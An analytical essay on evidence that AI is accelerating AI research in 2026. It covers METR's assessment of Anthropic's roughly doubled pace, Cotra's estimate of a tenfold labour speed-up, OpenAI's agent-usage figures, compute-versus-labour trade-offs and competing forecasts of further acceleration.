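Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute to see how well one replaces the other. Because this is expensive, they propose using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

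Doubling the staff would reveal very little, however. As the first column of the table of ceilings shows, it speeds research up by 41% if ρ is 0, where there is no ceiling, and by 40% if ρ is −0.2, where the ceiling is 32. No manager could estimate the speedup precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. With a hundred times the labour, the pace would rise tenfold at a ρ of 0, sixfold at −0.2 and twofold at −1, and an experiment could easily detect those differences. Only AI labour can grow a hundredfold at a reasonable cost. Trammell proposes a test of this kind, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time. It would show when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

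Researchers have since carried out parts of this programme. Patel and Han separated the effects of data and model design, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether improvements carry over to larger networks, though both worked far below the frontier. Data from randomised compute budgets are still missing, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues listed them among the data they would like to see.

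The closest substitute is METR's July 2026 study of the speedrun, which compares the cost of progress by people and by agents. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The two contestants who reported their GPU costs paid about $170 for the same gain, so human labour in this contest costs about 15 times as much as compute. This fits Davidson's view that ideas can be scarcer than tests. However, a speedrun takes minutes on eight GPUs, and contestants don't have to check whether their ideas still work at a much larger scale.

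For METR's agents the proportions were reversed, with most of the money going on experiments. Compute took a larger share of the budget once labour became cheap, which suggests, by the reasoning Whitfill and Wu applied to companies, that the two are complements. But the agents were also weaker researchers than the people, and METR's scaffold encouraged wasteful experiments.

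## How fast AI is speeding up its own development in 2026

The most detailed evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole company comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from the inside in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was now responsible for most of the speedup. A speedrun on eight GPUs can't measure this company-wide effect.

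### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

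The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data included models that Anthropic had not released, which METR could place on the same timeline by the day most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Adding the recent internal models made that interpretation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

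The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would necessarily make 1.9 an overestimate.

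METR's overall figure of about two also rests on evidence that the public can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful here because they separate better software from added compute. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

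The finding concerns "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The gap between the two kinds of work can be large. A March entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing software fixes written by recent agents. If that share stayed the same, the pace of progress would be unaffected, but the share could grow if companies train their models mainly on work that is easy to grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder at the top of the scale.

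### Whether AI is the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the causes add up, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

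Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The reasons for METR's own 80% figure are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same change OpenAI went through a year earlier, rather than an effect of coding agents. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Anthropic's scores did not speed up like this until late 2025, and as far as the sparse public data show, they have followed a roughly straight line since. Each company therefore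 sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so they may not explain Anthropic's either.

This fits METR's view of late 2025 well. It conflicts with METR's view of October 2026, when the company's newest internal models were still keeping up the faster pace. But either cause could produce a steady pace, and the evidence METR used to choose between them is not public.

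### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Software that used to provide half of all progress must now improve three times as fast, and software that provided two-thirds must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
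2. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about tenfold.

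She calls the result very uncertain. The second step is the most sensitive to its assumptions, as the production function from the discussion of bottlenecks shows. The table gives the speed-up in labour needed before any allowance for harder ideas:

| How labour and experiment compute combine | Software twice as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ρ = 0 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
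| Labour has a weight of 55%, ρ = 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third, ρ = 0 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −1 | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |
| Experiment compute rises as much as labour | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

If Cotra is right that experiment compute grew no faster than before, Anthropic's progress is evidence against the lowest ceilings, because with a ρ of −1, no number of AI researchers could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. But if the company also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, as in the last row, a two- to threefold gain in labour would be enough to explain the progress, which would then not be evidence for or against a ceiling.

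Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Ryan Greenblatt uses almost the same definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, AI provides a fourfold speed-up if a company would be just as happy without it but with technical staff who could do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a speed-up that large at the time.

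In October, Anthropic employees put the figure at about 12 in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging service. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The polls and Cotra's calculation could each be wrong by a factor of several, so their agreement may be partly luck.

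### What the companies measure

Anthropic has a policy reason to estimate its own acceleration, because its safety rules set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the risk report it published in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

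Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. The figure is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no staff time and nothing else had become faster, the staff could have done about 1.35 times as much as before. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

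Lines of code are an even less direct measure of progress. Engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends on how much extra code helps research. For example, if research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double output.

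In September, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This ratio doesn't measure how useful the work was. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

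Such uneven success rates limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a person needs three hours to do a task and half an hour to check an agent's attempt, and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. The average time falls to 1.1 hours at a 79% success rate, but only to 2.75 hours at 25%. A project with equal numbers of both kinds of task would get done about 1.5 times as fast, even though half of its tasks go 2.7 times as fast. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks that suit an agent, so success rates would probably be lower for research as a whole.

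### The record of discoveries

Public discoveries offer a way to check these figures without relying on a company's internal data. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate (*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR *Notes*, August 2026). Discoveries have an advantage over benchmark scores because a model can't have learned the answers in training. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them, and a simple count weights deep and minor results equally.

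Such a record can also change abruptly. The AI-generated proof of October 2026 lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication more than 20 times as far as all the work between 1990 and 2024 had, but it did not make any chip faster. Discoveries matter most for self-improvement when they save compute in training or research. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public log of such discoveries, and AI agents shared the credit for only four of its first 77 records.

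### The same research on a fixed stock of chips

Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period that METR studied. Suppose its training runs had stopped growing, but its compute for experiments had still increased every year. If software used to provide half of the company's progress and now improves three times as fast, as in Cotra's first step, Anthropic would still improve its models 1.5 times as fast as it once did with both software and larger training runs. This assumes that the new designs don't depend on larger runs.

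The second assumption fails on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli points out that AI gives a company a strong reason to expand its experiments. If each researcher can produce 2.5 times as many ideas, the company will want 2.5 times as much compute to test them. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

When labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for the rest. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then drops from METR's figure of 80% to 44%, with another 36% attributed to experiment compute. In this model, a 2.5-fold rise in both inputs makes software progress 2.5 times as fast. The same rise in labour with a fixed stock of chips makes it only about 1.7 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

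Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its experiment compute rose that much. If it doubled only once for every three doublings in researchers' productivity, AI's share would be 63%. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the additional experiments, since the company would have had less use for them without AI. That is a reasonable way to explain Anthropic's progress, but a laboratory that can't get more chips can't add experiment compute when its researchers become more productive.

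On a fixed stock of chips, compute used to run AI researchers is unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. However, the finding applies to a company that expects to buy more chips.

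### Forecasts

Future progress depends on whether the pace doubled only once or will keep doubling. If Anthropic keeps progressing at twice its old pace, the three years from October 2025 will bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 14 years' worth. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better AI will speed up researchers more and more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace alone doesn't establish this. Progress accelerates by itself only if each gain raises research productivity enough, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate means about 15% per ECI point.

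In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts much faster progress than it did before. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends heavily on that estimate being accurate.

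Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August reaches about 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches about 92% in February 2027. However, the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa at METR used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032.

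Other forecasters expect the pace to slow again. *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand faster than the rest. A slowdown would also be likely if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview might be temporary if Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. METR's later finding on training compute makes that explanation less likely for the acceleration as a whole.

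The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the acceleration to fade even though AI helps to improve AI. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because losses reduce the benefit of each round. In Burtsev's terms, a low χ keeps R below 1. Failed attempts could be one source of these losses. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks in October, but their success rate had doubled in seven months, so the losses from failed attempts, at least, were shrinking.
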